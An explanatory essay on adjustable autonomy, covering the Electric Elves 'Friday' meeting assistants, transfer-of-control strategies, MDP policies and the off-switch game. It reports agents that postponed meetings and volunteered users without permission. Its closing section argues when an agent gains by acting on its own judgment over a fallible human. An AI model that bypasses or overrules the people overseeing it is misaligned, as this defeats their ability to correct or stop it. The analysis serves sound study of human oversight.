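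Predicting delays doesn't require publishing anyone's location. Friday could have used the GPS data privately and told the other attendees only that its user would be 15 minutes late. That would still have revealed something, but much less than a record of where the person went all day. It would also have meant giving up the web page, which people liked, so the group faced a tradeoff.

The AI Incident Database's *Machine Personal Assistants Failed to Maintain Social Norms* lists the project as a case in which assistants violated their users' privacy. The 2002 article makes a weaker claim, that users felt they had less privacy. The users were also members of the research team, who knew what the system collected and could change it. Employees whose manager told them to carry a GPS receiver would have much more reason to complain.

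Several of the four failures also broke social norms. People are generally more careful about cancelling on a director than on a close colleague, they don't announce a five-minute delay 50 times, and they don't usually volunteer someone else for a talk without permission. A human assistant would know these things without needing examples of each, but Friday's trees could learn them only from its user's past answers.

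The agents also changed how people behaved. Some users arrived a minute or two early for meetings because they worried that their agent would decide they were late and postpone the meeting. This was a small burden, and their colleagues may have welcomed it, but it meant that users were working around the errors of agents that were supposed to adapt to them.

Such adjustments can also make an agent look better than it is. If people come early to avoid mistaken postponements, the agent makes fewer of them, even though its judgment hasn't improved. A record of its errors wouldn't include the time people spent waiting in the meeting room to prevent them.

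The group replaced the trees with a method that compared the drawbacks of different actions and planned ahead. The researchers report that this method never repeated the four failures. The loss of privacy and the early arrivals continued, and the researchers describe them as downsides of using the agents, although most users felt comfortable with the agents.

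## What should an agent do when the person does not reply?

Friday used the same five-minute limit for every decision it handed to its user. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* instead has the agent choose among many plans, called transfer-of-control strategies. Each is a sequence of transfers and delays that the agent follows until whoever has control makes the decision.

The paper writes these plans in shorthand. H gives control to the human user and A gives it to the agent, with any time limit in parentheses, so H(5)A means "ask, wait five minutes, then decide alone". H alone means asking and waiting for as long as it takes. D is a coordination change, an action that gains time by changing what others expect, such as postponing a meeting. HDHA means asking, postponing the meeting if no reply comes, giving the user more time, and then deciding alone.

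A strategy starts with a transfer, and each later step can be a transfer or a coordination change. With one user and one agent, that allows 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 162 sequences of five steps, not counting different time limits. Many of them are pointless, but the agent needs a way to compare the rest.

### The four ingredients

Suppose a meeting starts at 3:00, everyone else is in the room, and Friday has to tell them whether its user is coming. Friday needs four things to compare strategies.

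The model's inputs include the quality of each party's decision, meaning its expected utility ignoring any delay. If the right announcement is worth 10 and the wrong one −2, a user who always knows whether they are coming has a quality of 10, and a Friday agent that is right half the time has a quality of 4. In the full model, quality can change over time.

The agent also needs the probability that the person will reply as time passes, because an excellent decision-maker who never answers is no help to the people waiting for a decision.

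The third component is the wait cost, W(t), of leaving a decision unmade for t minutes. The model assumes that W(t) never decreases and that it stops growing at some deadline, such as the end of the meeting.

Finally, an agent can change the plan it is coordinating, for example by postponing a meeting. This annoys people, but it also reduces the harm of waiting a few more minutes for a reply.

The equations leave out how much a question bothers the person who has to answer it. Subtracting a penalty for asking from the value of every strategy that contains a question would account for this.

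### Expected utility

If the agent decides at once, the result is the quality of its decision minus any wait cost already due. If it asks, the result depends on when the reply comes, so the calculation has to cover every possible moment. Write q(A) and q(H) for the two qualities, r(t) for the probability per minute of a reply at time t, and S(T) for the probability that the user still hasn't replied at time T. Then:

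- A: q(A) − W(0)
- H: ∫₀^∞ r(t) × [q(H) − W(t)] dt
- H(T)A: ∫₀ᵀ r(t) × [q(H) − W(t)] dt + S(T) × [q(A) − W(T)]

The integral adds up the results of a reply at each moment, weighted by how likely the reply is to arrive then. The last term in the third formula covers the cases in which no reply arrives and the agent decides at time T.

Now suppose that replies take 5 minutes on average and are again memoryless, so a reply is equally likely at any moment of the wait. Each minute of waiting subtracts 1. Acting at once gives 4. Asking and waiting without limit gives 10 − 5 = 5, because the user always decides eventually and the average wait is 5 minutes.

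With H(5)A, the user replies in time with a probability of 1 − 1/e, or 63.2 percent:

- Expected quality: 0.632 × 10 + 0.368 × 4 = 7.79
- Expected wait cost: 5 × 0.632 = 3.16
- Expected utility: 7.79 − 3.16 = 4.63

So the five-minute limit is better than acting at once but worse than having no limit, and the same is true of any other limit. With a limit of T minutes, the expected utility is 5 − e^(−T/5), which rises from 4 towards 5 as T grows but never reaches 5. If Friday has waited five minutes without a reply, it can't recover that time, and it faces the same choice as it did at 3:00. It can still expect to wait another 5 minutes, at a loss of 5, for a decision that is better by 6, so if asking was right at the start, continuing to wait is right too.

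If the user is out with a handheld and takes an hour to reply on average, acting at once still gives 4, while waiting without limit gives 10 − 60 = −50. H(5)A gives about −0.32, because the reply rarely arrives in time and the others nearly always wait the full five minutes. With this penalty for waiting, asking is better than acting only if the average reply takes less than six minutes.

Even that assumes that asking doesn't bother the user. If interrupting a user at their desk subtracts 1.5, the value of asking and waiting falls from 5 to 3.5, and Friday should decide alone.

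### When to take control back

A steady loss per minute is not very realistic for a meeting. Few people mind waiting two minutes, but after twenty they have probably given up on the meeting and lost part of their afternoon. Suppose instead that the loss after t minutes is 0.1 × t², which is 0.1 after one minute, 2.5 after five and 40 after twenty. Replies still take 5 minutes on average.

Waiting without limit still has an expected utility of 5, by coincidence, but a time limit is now much better than none:

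| Time limit | Steady wait cost | Accelerating wait cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act at once | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 minutes | 4.33 | 5.67 |
| 5 minutes | 4.63 | 6.47 |
| 6 minutes | 4.70 | 6.51 |
| 10 minutes | 4.86 | 6.22 |
| 20 minutes | 4.98 | 5.35 |
| No limit | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The best limit on waiting is six minutes. Replies come at a rate of 0.2 per minute and a reply improves the decision by 6, so another minute of waiting brings an expected benefit of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The loss from another minute starts near zero and grows by 0.2 every minute, reaching 1.2 after six minutes, at 3:06. The same comparison determined how long an assistant should wait for a natural break before interrupting someone.

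The paper proves in its first lemma that a strategy should end with the agent deciding alone if, at some moment, the expected loss from leaving control with the person indefinitely would exceed the difference in quality between the person's decision and the agent's. With the steady wait cost, the expected further loss is always 5 and the difference is 6, so Friday should never take control back. With the accelerating cost, the expected further loss after t minutes is 5 + t, which passes 6 at 3:01.

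Friday should still not decide at 3:01, because waiting until 3:06 is better than either deciding then or waiting forever, the two options the lemma compares. The lemma shows whether the sequence should end in A, but the agent has to work out the timing separately.

The researchers used a steeper, exponentially growing wait cost for the Electric Elves. Waiting indefinitely (H) then has a very low expected utility, because a few very late replies outweigh everything else. For a small meeting with the user in their office, they estimated an expected utility of 14.8 for acting at once, 41.9 for asking and then acting if no reply comes (HA), and −277 for H. If the user was away from the department, HA was still worth 31.4, but H fell to about −60 million. The size of that last figure means little, because it depends on how long the cost grows before the deadline.

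An agent may also be right to take back control when replies become slower, even if the wait cost is steady. If the user leaves their desk and gets into a car, for example, the average reply time might jump from 5 minutes to 60, and Friday should then decide at once instead of finishing its planned wait.

Friday may not know that the user has left, but the longer it waits without a reply, the more likely it is that they are out. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the user is at their desk, with an average reply time of 5 minutes, and a 10 percent chance that they are out, with an average of 60 minutes. After 18 minutes without a reply, the chance that they are out has risen to 75 percent. With a steady wait cost of 1 per minute, Friday should give up after just under four minutes. The argument for waiting indefinitely therefore depends heavily on replies being memoryless. The researchers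 consider this a reasonable approximation for people who move around, but it fits best when the agent's sensors already show where the person is.

### When a postponement pays

Friday can also avoid choosing between a poor decision and a long wait by postponing the meeting. The model treats this as winding back the clock. Suppose Friday announces at time Δ that the meeting will start v minutes later than planned, at a price of d. Before the announcement, the wait cost builds up as usual and reaches W(Δ). Afterwards, it builds up as if the time were v minutes earlier, so by time t it has grown by a further

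W(t − v) − W(Δ − v)

One of the paper's formulas reverses the signs of these two terms, so a longer wait after the postponement would improve the result. The verbal definition and the paper's full equation for HDHA match the version here.

Write W′(t) for the total wait cost after a postponement, W(Δ) + W(t − v) − W(Δ − v). The expected utility of HDHA, with the agent taking control back at time T, is then the sum of three parts:

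- Replies before the postponement: ∫₀^Δ r(t) × [q(H) − W(t)] dt
- Replies after it: ∫_Δ^T r(t) × [q(H) − W′(t) − d] dt
- No reply by T: S(T) × [q(A) − W′(T) − d]

Suppose Friday can move the meeting from 3:00 to 3:15 for a penalty of 3, which includes the annoyance of people already in the room. The wait cost is zero until the scheduled time, then accelerates as before. The best plan is H(3)DH(18)A. Friday asks at 3:00, postpones at 3:03 if it has heard nothing, and decides alone at 3:21, six minutes after the new start, if there is still no reply.

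Each minute that Friday holds off announcing the postponement, it has about a 20 percent chance of getting a reply that makes the postponement unnecessary. Such a reply avoids the loss of 3 from postponing, so holding off gains an expected 0.6 per minute. The loss from keeping people waiting reaches 0.6 per minute at 3:03, so Friday makes the announcement then.

There are three ways this plan can go:

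- The user replies before 3:03 (45.1 percent). The result is 9.74 on average.
- The user replies between 3:03 and 3:15 (49.9 percent). The result is 10, minus 0.9 for the first three minutes and 3 for the postponement, or 6.1.
- The user hasn't replied by 3:15 (5.0 percent). Friday is then in the same position as at 3:00, where the best HA strategy was worth 6.51, but it has already lost 3.9, which leaves 2.61.

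The weighted average is 7.57, compared with 6.51 for the best strategy without a postponement.

By the second lemma, a delay belongs in the strategy only if it improves the expected result by more than the harm it causes. The improvement depends on how much more harm each minute does after the old start time than before the new one. If every minute did the same harm, the delay would achieve nothing.

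It also depends on how quickly people reply. The next table keeps everything in the example the same except the average reply time, and uses the best timing in each row:

| Average reply time | Best HA | Best HDHA | Gain from postponing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 minutes | 9.20 | 9.22 | 0.02 |
| 5 minutes | 6.51 | 7.57 | 1.06 |
| 10 minutes | 4.82 | 6.06 | 1.24 |
| 20 minutes | 4.22 | 4.33 | 0.11 |
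| 60 minutes | 4.02 | 2.35 | −1.67 |

Postponing a meeting is most valuable when the chance of a reply is moderate. A user who usually replies in two minutes will almost certainly reply before Friday needs to move the meeting. For a user who usually takes an hour, 15 extra minutes bring only a 22 percent chance of a reply, which is worth about 1.3, less than the 3 that Friday loses by postponing. For users between these extremes, the extra minutes often determine whether a reply arrives. The researchers found the same pattern with their exponential wait cost.

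Estimates for the Electric Elves suggest that postponing a meeting often makes little difference. They compare two strategies, HA, in which the agent asks the user and then acts if there is no reply, and HDA, in which it postpones the meeting before acting. The comparison covers six situations, combining two kinds of meeting with three locations for the user. Postponing helped in only one, a small meeting with the user in the office, where it raised the expected utility from 41.9 to 42.05. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, it lowered the expected utility from 14.6 to 7.7.

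### How many postponements?

If one postponement helps, a second may or may not help too. By the third lemma, any number of delays can be the best number, depending on the penalties for waiting, the reply probabilities and the decision qualities.

In the example, postponing is worthwhile if the penalty for it is below about 5.4. If the penalty were always 3, Friday would face the same choice at 3:15 as it did at 3:00, so it should postpone again at 3:18 if it still had no reply, and keep doing so every 15 minutes. But people get more annoyed each time, so the penalty should rise. If the penalties are 3, 4 and 6, Friday should postpone at most twice, because the third penalty is larger than anything it could gain by postponing again. If the first penalty is already 6, it shouldn't postpone at all.

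Postponing twice in quick succession rarely makes sense, even if the second postponement is no more disruptive than the first. Waiting does little harm just after the first postponement, so a second one would prevent little. Postponing after the deadline is also useless, because further waiting no longer adds harm.

### Strategies with more than one person

An agent may have more than one person to ask. It might first give control to a director, whose judgment is best but who replies slowly, then to a deputy who usually answers quickly, and finally decide alone. This order makes sense when waiting does little harm at first but a quick reply matters more later.

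To find out how often such sequences are useful, the researchers generated random situations with between 3 and 25 possible decision-makers. Each had a random decision quality that stayed constant over time and a random average reply time. Replies were memoryless, meaning that the time already waited did not change the expected remaining wait. One decision-maker was an agent that responded instantly but made worse decisions than anyone else. The penalty for waiting grew exponentially at a rate that varied between situations, and the penalty for a coordination change and its length were also random. The researchers then computed the best strategy for each situation.

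In about 70 percent of cases, the best strategy had more than one transfer of control. When the wait cost grew very slowly, the best strategy was usually to hand the decision to the best judge and wait. When it grew quickly, most of the best strategies gave the best judge a brief chance to reply, and then the agent decided alone. Longer sequences were best when the wait cost grew at rates in between, and even these usually had fewer than eight actions.

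The 70 percent figure includes plain HA, so it doesn't mean that 70 percent of situations call for an elaborate plan. It also depends on the ranges from which the researchers drew their random numbers, and it would have been lower if waiting had done negligible harm in most of the situations. The experiment does show that the advantage of taking control back extends beyond meetings in one office.

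The model also fits results from another group's experiment. In 2001, Goodrich, Olsen, Crandall and Palmer tested four ways of controlling a robot, from steering it remotely to letting it run by itself, and measured how its performance fell as the operator neglected it for longer. Neglect reduced performance less when the robot was more autonomous. The Electric Elves researchers described each control system as a strategy, plotted its expected utility against the probability of a reply, and got curves of the same shape. This is modest support, since they already knew the results and were only trying to match the shape.

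In *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination* (2004), Scerri, Sycara and Tambe applied the strategies to a group of many unmanned aircraft and a few people. For each important decision, a piece of software moved around the group and either got a person's input or made the decision itself. The aim was to let people make key decisions without slow responses disrupting the aircraft's coordination.

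### Several questions for the same person

The 2002 model covers a single decision, but its creators point out that a user given many decisions at once is less likely to reply promptly to any of them. *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, the 2026 analysis of agents that can search for a missing requirement or ask about it, addresses this problem by considering several agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

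In this model, an agent can keep searching after it has asked, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer first. In one example, each period of delay is a loss of 1, the person is available half the time, and answering is a loss of 1 to them. A successful search therefore saves 3, because it avoids two expected periods of waiting and the person doesn't have to answer. Each search is a loss of 0.1, so the agent should keep searching as long as the chance of success is above about 3 percent, which in this example means until five searches have failed.

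The best order for answering questions depends on all the tasks that are waiting. Suppose task A is urgent, but there is a 75 percent chance that its answer is in the records. Task B is less urgent, and the chance is only 10 percent. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A's question first. Now add task C, which is the least urgent and whose answer isn't in the records. The person should then start with B, because A's agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime, leaving the person free to help C next.

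No score that rates each question separately can produce both orders, so the paper proposes a policy that estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. Over 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the policy's average cost was within 0.07 percent of the best possible. A similar policy that ignored competition between tasks was only 1.24 percent above the best, so competition hardly matters on average when there are few tasks. With 48 tasks, accounting for competition reduced costs by 12 percent.

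Unlike Friday, these agents never act on a guess. If an agent's searches fail, it has to wait for the person, however long that takes, which is strategy H. The paper leaves for future work an agent that can go ahead on its best guess and redo the work if the guess was wrong.

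## How did the Electric Elves compute when to ask?

The formulas for transfer-of-control strategies evaluate one fixed plan at a time and assume that the user stays in the same place, but the best plan can change when the user moves. The researchers therefore replaced the decision trees with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model for making a series of decisions under uncertainty. Solving an MDP gives a policy, which lists the best action for every situation the agent might face.

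An MDP consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and rewards. The next state depends only on the present state and the action, so anything in the past that matters has to be part of the state.

### The delay MDP

Friday's main decision was what to tell the others when its user might miss a meeting. For this it used what *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* calls the delay MDP. Each state recorded:

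- who had control of the decision
- the user's reply, if there was one
- the time relative to the meeting's current start
- the time for which people had originally scheduled the meeting
- the user's location, such as their office, the meeting room or somewhere outside the department
- the status of the meeting, including how often Friday had already postponed it

There were 2,800 states for each meeting, mainly because the researchers divided time very finely. The decision trees had kept no count of postponements.

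In each state, Friday could ask the user, wait, postpone the meeting by various amounts, cancel it, or announce that the user would or would not attend. Waiting leaves things as they are for one more step, which can be the best choice when it is too early to ask.

After Friday asks or waits, the clock moves forward one step, and the user may reply or go somewhere else. If reply times are memoryless and average five minutes, a user who hasn't replied yet has an 18 percent chance of replying in the next minute. The paper's table of probabilities leaves out the condition that the user hasn't replied yet, so taken literally, it would make such a user less likely to reply with each minute that passed. Postponing a meeting takes no time and sets the clock back, for example from five minutes after the start to ten minutes before it.

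### The rewards

Friday's policy maximizes the expected total of the rewards it collects along the way. In the delay MDP, the reward for taking an action in a state is

R = Q − λ₁f₁ − λ₂f₂ + λ₃f₃ − λ₄f₄

The λs are weights that the researchers set, and the other terms are:

- Q, the value of the user's reply, if one has arrived. Friday assumes that replies are always correct, so a user who asks for a 15-minute delay will be there in 15 minutes.
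- f₁, the disruption from rescheduling. It depends on the number of attendees, the length of the delay and how close the original start is. From the fourth postponement on, it is infinite.
- f₂, the harm from the user arriving late while the others wait. Friday estimates the lateness from the user's location.
- f₃, the value of the meeting. It is highest if the user attends, lower if the others meet without the user, and zero if there is no meeting.
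- f₄, the bother of a question, which is greater for a message to a mobile phone than for a dialog box on a workstation.

(The paper puts a plus sign before the last term, which works only if f₄ is negative.)

The strategy formulas have no term like f₄. The quality of Friday's decisions has no term here because it follows from f₂ and f₃. For example, when Friday considers a 15-minute delay, it averages over the possibilities that the user will arrive by then, at the original time, or even later.

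The infinite value of f₁ effectively bans a fourth postponement. The researchers credit planning ahead for Friday never again postponing a meeting dozens of times, but the ban alone would have prevented this. The MDP's contribution was to determine what Friday should do once it had used up its postponements.

### From "ask" to "wait" to "delay"

Chalupsky and colleagues describe one policy that the MDP produced. For a meeting at 3:00, it works like this:

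1. If the user has not arrived by 2:55, Friday asks what to do.
2. If the user still has not arrived at 3:00, Friday waits.
3. If the user has not arrived by 3:05, Friday postpones the meeting by 15 minutes without further consultation.

An example with invented numbers shows how a calculation can produce this sequence. Suppose the result is worth 10 if the user replies or walks in, 6 if Friday postpones the meeting, and 3 if it announces that the user isn't coming. In each five-minute step, the chance that the user will reply or walk in is 50 percent if Friday has asked and 20 percent if it hasn't. Asking subtracts 0.5. Keeping the others waiting subtracts 1 for the first five minutes after 3:00 and 4 for the next five.

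The calculation starts with the last step and works backwards:

- At 3:05, waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 − 4 = 4. Postponing is worth 6, so Friday should postpone.
- At 3:00, waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 − 1 = 7, so Friday should wait.
- At 2:55, asking is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7 − 0.5 = 8. Holding the question back until 3:00 is worth only 7.2, so Friday should ask.

The 6 in the second line and the 7 in the third are the values of the best choice at the next step, which is how the policy takes later options into account. Friday can wait at 3:00 because it will still be able to postpone at 3:05.

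Now suppose that at 3:00 the GPS receiver shows the user driving away, which reduces the chance of a reply in the next five minutes to 8 percent. Waiting is then worth 0.08 × 10 + 0.92 × 6 − 1 = 5.3, so Friday should postpone immediately. It doesn't need to recalculate, because the policy already contains an action for that state.

For the full problem, Friday used value iteration, a standard method that starts with rough values for all the states. It repeatedly updates each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it, until the values barely change.

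### Did Friday do what the model predicted?

The researchers compared the policy with the strategy formulas in six situations where the user did not move. In the table, H means giving the user control, A means that Friday decides, and D means a postponement.

| Meeting and user's location | A | HA | HDA | What Friday did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small, in the office | 14.8 | 41.9 | 42.05 | DDHDA |
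| Small, away from the department | 14.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 | DDHA |
| Small, at the meeting place | 14.8 | 39.2 | 39.1 | HA |
| Large, in the office | 14.6 | 30.74 | 30.65 | DDHA |
| Large, away from the department | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.7 | DDHA |
| Large, at the meeting place | 14.5 | 25.1 | 23.5 | HA |

Asking without a time limit (H) scored far below everything else in all six cases, and Friday never used it.

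If we ignore the initial postponements, Friday followed the highest-scoring strategy in all six cases, though in the fifth case asking first scored the same as acting at once. This match mostly confirms that the researchers programmed the MDP correctly, because its rewards came from the same model with similar estimates. The researchers treat the match as confirmation of the model, but it can't show whether those estimates were right.

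Ignoring the opening postponements is also a large concession. In four of the six cases, Friday postponed the meeting twice before asking anyone. The researchers explain that postponing allowed time for Friday's uncertainty to shrink, a benefit the simpler formulas don't represent. That is reasonable, but colleagues would have noticed the two postponements much more than the question that followed.

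### Why Friday asked most at middling costs

The researchers also changed the weights in the reward function one at a time, recomputed the policy, and counted the states in which it chose each action.

As the weight on rescheduling, λ₁, increased, Friday asked its user in more states at first and then in fewer. A small example shows why. Suppose the user is equally likely to be 15 minutes late or not to come at all. Postponing the meeting gains 4 if the user is late and 0 if the user isn't coming, minus d in either case for disrupting the others. The alternative, announcing that the user isn't coming, is worth 0.

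| Disruption d | Postpone | Announce absence | Best choice after an answer | Value of the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Friday should always postpone if postponing does no harm, and never if it does more harm than it could ever repair, regardless of the user's answer. The answer is most useful between these extremes, where it determines which action is better. If asking carries a penalty of 0.6, counting both the bother and the risk of getting no reply, Friday should ask only when the harm d is between 1.2 and 2.8.

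As expected, when λ₁ rose, Friday postponed the meeting in fewer states and announced in more states that its user wasn't coming.

Friday also asked most often at a middle value of λ₂, the weight on keeping others waiting, but it asked less at high values for a different reason. At low values, a wrong guess about the user's arrival does little harm, so Friday doesn't need to ask. At high values, a wrong guess does great harm, but so does a slow reply, so Friday has to act even though its judgment is poor. It also became more willing to postpone at high values, but only after it had already postponed twice, because a third postponement, normally too annoying to be worthwhile, was then better than leaving people waiting in the room.

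So a designer can't predict whether higher stakes will lead to more or fewer questions without knowing the current setting. An agent that asks less as the harm from delay increases may be working correctly.

When the researchers varied the average reply time, the number of questions stayed nearly constant over a long range, dropped quickly, and then stayed nearly constant again. They explain that the user's decisions were better than Friday's by a similar amount in most states, so once the expected loss from waiting passed that amount, the best action changed in many states at about the same time. The policy was least stable when they varied the value of holding the meeting without the user, because that changed both what each announcement was worth and how good Friday's guesses were.

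The researchers report that small changes to their own settings (2 for rescheduling, 1 for waiting, 0.25 for the meeting without the user) had little effect, but they caution that this might not hold in other applications. Even where the policy changes abruptly, a small error in a setting loses very little, according to the model, because the two actions have equal expected utility at the point where the policy switches between them.

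The tests count all states equally, although some hardly ever occur, so they don't show how often the system would ask a real user a question. The researchers also varied the three main weights one at a time, and several moderate errors together might have a larger effect.

### Rules that users could set

The reward function contained the researchers' estimates of how well each user made decisions and how quickly they replied. Users often know these things better, but few could express them as weights and probabilities. The researchers therefore built a tool that let users constrain the policy. A user could forbid a state, forbid an action in certain states, or require that Friday reach a state or take an action at some point.

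Some users did not let Friday move meetings to lunchtime. Others did not let it act alone in certain circumstances. For instance, someone who always answers questions when in the office at meeting time could require Friday to ask in that situation.

A constraint, unlike a large penalty, can't be outweighed by the wait cost. Suppose a user gives a noon meeting a penalty of 50. If Friday projects that the wait cost will grow exponentially and reach several hundred, it will move the meeting to noon despite the penalty. If the user forbids noon meetings instead, Friday eliminates that option before comparing utilities. It first prefers policies that can't break a prohibition, then those that satisfy more of the requirements, and uses expected utility only to choose among the remaining policies.

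Applying the user's constraints also requires looking ahead. If they rule out every action in some state, that state is forbidden too, and Friday must avoid any earlier action that could lead there, however small the probability. When the user requires something, Friday must choose actions that are certain to meet the requirement. If no policy satisfies every constraint, prohibitions take priority over requirements, and Friday can detect the conflict and notify the user.

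The researchers prove that the resulting policy has zero probability of breaking a prohibition whenever that is possible. The proof works backwards from the states where a violation happens to the states one step before them, then two steps before, and so on. It uses only which states can follow which, not how likely or valuable they are, so the guarantee holds even if all the utilities are wrong and the probabilities are badly off.

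The guarantee that Friday will follow a user's rule fails if the model assigns zero probability to something that can happen, or if Friday is mistaken about which state it is in. It also covers only the rule itself, which may have bad consequences. For example, a user might require Friday to ask whenever the user is in the office, then be on a long phone call when a meeting begins. Friday can't take back control until the state changes, so the others are left waiting in the meeting room, as they were with the first decision trees.

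To see how much the constraints narrowed Friday's choices, the researchers applied all the users' constraints, ten in total, to a single version of the delay MDP. The constraints eliminated 1,180 of its 2,760 states and reduced the average number of actions available in each remaining state from 3.3 to 2.5. The number of possible policies fell to roughly the square root of the original number, which was still enormous, and no single user had supplied all ten constraints. The constraints therefore could not replace the calculation, but they sped it up by 28 percent for this version and by 53 percent for an enlarged one with 4,400 states.

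### Seven months of use

Ten members of the research group used the agents between June and December 2000. The researchers say that everyday use by a number of people began only after the MDP had replaced the decision trees, but they don't give a date for the change. The agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed, counting regular meetings cancelled for reasons such as travel. Friday usually made at least half of those delays by itself.

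These figures show that Friday and its users both made many of the decisions, but not whether Friday made the right ones, because the researchers don't report how often a user disagreed with a postponement. The totals depend heavily on a few people. Some users had fewer than 20 meetings and others more than 250, and one user with 250 meetings would account for more than a third of the total.

The researchers' strongest evidence is that the agents never repeated the four earlier failures. The remaining errors were typically questions asked a few minutes too early. But even if we treat the meetings as independent, zero failures in 700 is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about one in 230. We also don't know the decision trees' failure rate, so we can't tell how large the improvement was.

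The users had built the system, so they also understood why Friday acted as it did and had a professional interest in its success. They concede that user feedback is subjective, which makes it hard to say whether a decision was the best one.

The group also ran no controlled comparison. It could have alternated weekly between the MDP and a simple rule, such as asking, postponing once by 15 minutes, and then announcing that the user wasn't coming, without ever cancelling a meeting. That rule would also have avoided the meeting failures. The MDP was probably better than the decision trees, since it accounted for the harm that bad decisions do, but the record doesn't show that Friday needed 2,800 states to do so.

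### Three lines of code

The researchers found that they didn't need an MDP for one of the decisions. In the auctions for research talks, an auctioneer agent had to decide when to stop waiting for bids and choose a speaker. The human team leader could also choose, and sometimes had reasons the agent didn't know about. If the agent closed the auction too early, it might miss a better speaker or the leader's choice, but if it waited too long, the speaker would have little time to prepare.

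Because the MDP had worked for meetings, the researchers built one for auctions too, but it did much the same thing every time. The meetings were alike, so the wait cost was the same, and the group's bids arrived in a fairly regular pattern even though individual members bid unpredictably. The researchers therefore replaced the MDP code with three lines that implemented HA, in which the team leader has control for a while and then the agent decides. The time of the switch depended on the number of bids, which served as an estimate of how good the agent's choice would be.

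The researchers checked the three-line replacement against the logs of three auctions. The MDP had closed them with 25, 14 and 29 percent of the available time left, and the replacement would have closed them with 26, 20 and 23 percent left. In a four-day auction, the largest difference would be about six hours. The MDP responded more closely to each new bid, but both methods produced the same result.

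Three auctions are a small sample, and the three-line rule handled only the ordinary cases. Of seven listed auctions, the agent chose the speaker in five, and people chose in the other two because of unusual circumstances, such as a first-time visitor. Still, the comparison supports the researchers' earlier suggestion that a simple rule can work where conditions are steady. Designing the MDP also helped them find the rule. They had to write down the wait cost, the reply times and the quality of each party's decisions, and could then see that these barely changed between auctions.

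## Should an agent defer to a person who can be wrong?

Friday treated every reply as correct, but people misread questions and misjudge their own plans. If an agent takes this into account, it will sometimes do better by acting on its own judgment than by letting the person decide.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot has reason to let a human switch it off. In their game, the robot is considering a single action and moves first. It can:

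- act at once, bypassing the human
- switch itself off, which has a utility of 0
- tell the human what it intends to do and wait, so that the human can either allow the action or switch the robot off

The robot aims only to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure how good the action would be for them. The human is rational, meaning they allow the action exactly when it would leave them better off. In the game, waiting does no harm, so late and missing replies are left out.

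Under these premises, the robot never does worse by waiting, because the human allows the action only if it is good and stops it only if it would do harm. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or harmful, even if it is 99 percent sure that the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is the same result as the theorem that free information can't hurt, because the robot learns from the human's choice whether the action is good. If the switch went off at random, the robot would learn nothing from it and have no reason to wait.

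### How much human error is too much?

Suppose an assistant is deciding whether to accept a client's invitation on its user's behalf. The probability that the user would want it to accept is 0.6. Accepting is worth +10 if the user would want it and −10 otherwise. Doing nothing is worth 0.

- Accepting without asking: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- Letting a perfect judge decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

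Now suppose the user gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever answer is correct. The user then allows a good acceptance with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e:

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Deferring to the user is better than accepting without asking when 6 − 10e > 2, or e < 0.4. So the assistant should defer even to a user who is wrong a third of the time.

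| Probability that the action is good | Act alone | Perfect judge | Deferring wins if e is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 6 | 8 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.01 |

When the two stakes are equal, the assistant should defer if the user is less likely to be wrong than it is. The surer the assistant is, the less human error it takes to make deferring the worse choice. At the extreme, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with no doubt about the action's value should wait only if the human is perfectly rational. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

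When a wrong acceptance does more harm than a right one does good, an assistant should defer even to a less reliable person, because that person's check might prevent a large loss. If a wrong acceptance is worth −100 instead of −10, for example, an assistant that is 95 percent sure should defer as long as the person's error rate e is below about 0.34.

The theorem about free information covers an agent that keeps the decision and treats the answer as evidence, so it doesn't rule out a loss from asking when the agent defers to the answer. Suppose the assistant is 95 percent sure and the user, who is wrong 10 percent of the time, says no. The assistant would still put the chance that accepting is right at 68 percent, so it would accept anyway and the answer would change nothing. If it obeys the "no" instead, it expects to lose 0.5 compared with acting alone. An agent that overrules people whenever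 it finds their answers unconvincing would avoid this loss, but it would also defeat the purpose of an off switch.

A fixed error rate is a simplification, since people may make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also model a "noisily rational" human, who allows an action worth U with probability

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 5, the person is wrong 12 percent of the time about an action worth +10 or −10, and 45 percent of the time about one worth +1 or −1. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

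σ² × (how steeply the chance of approval rises with U, on average) − |μ| × (the chance that the human overrides the robot's best guess)

Waiting is therefore better than acting when the robot is unsure and the person's answers reflect what is good for them, and worse when the robot expects its best guess to do a lot of good and the person often overrides it.

### Objections to trusting the calculation

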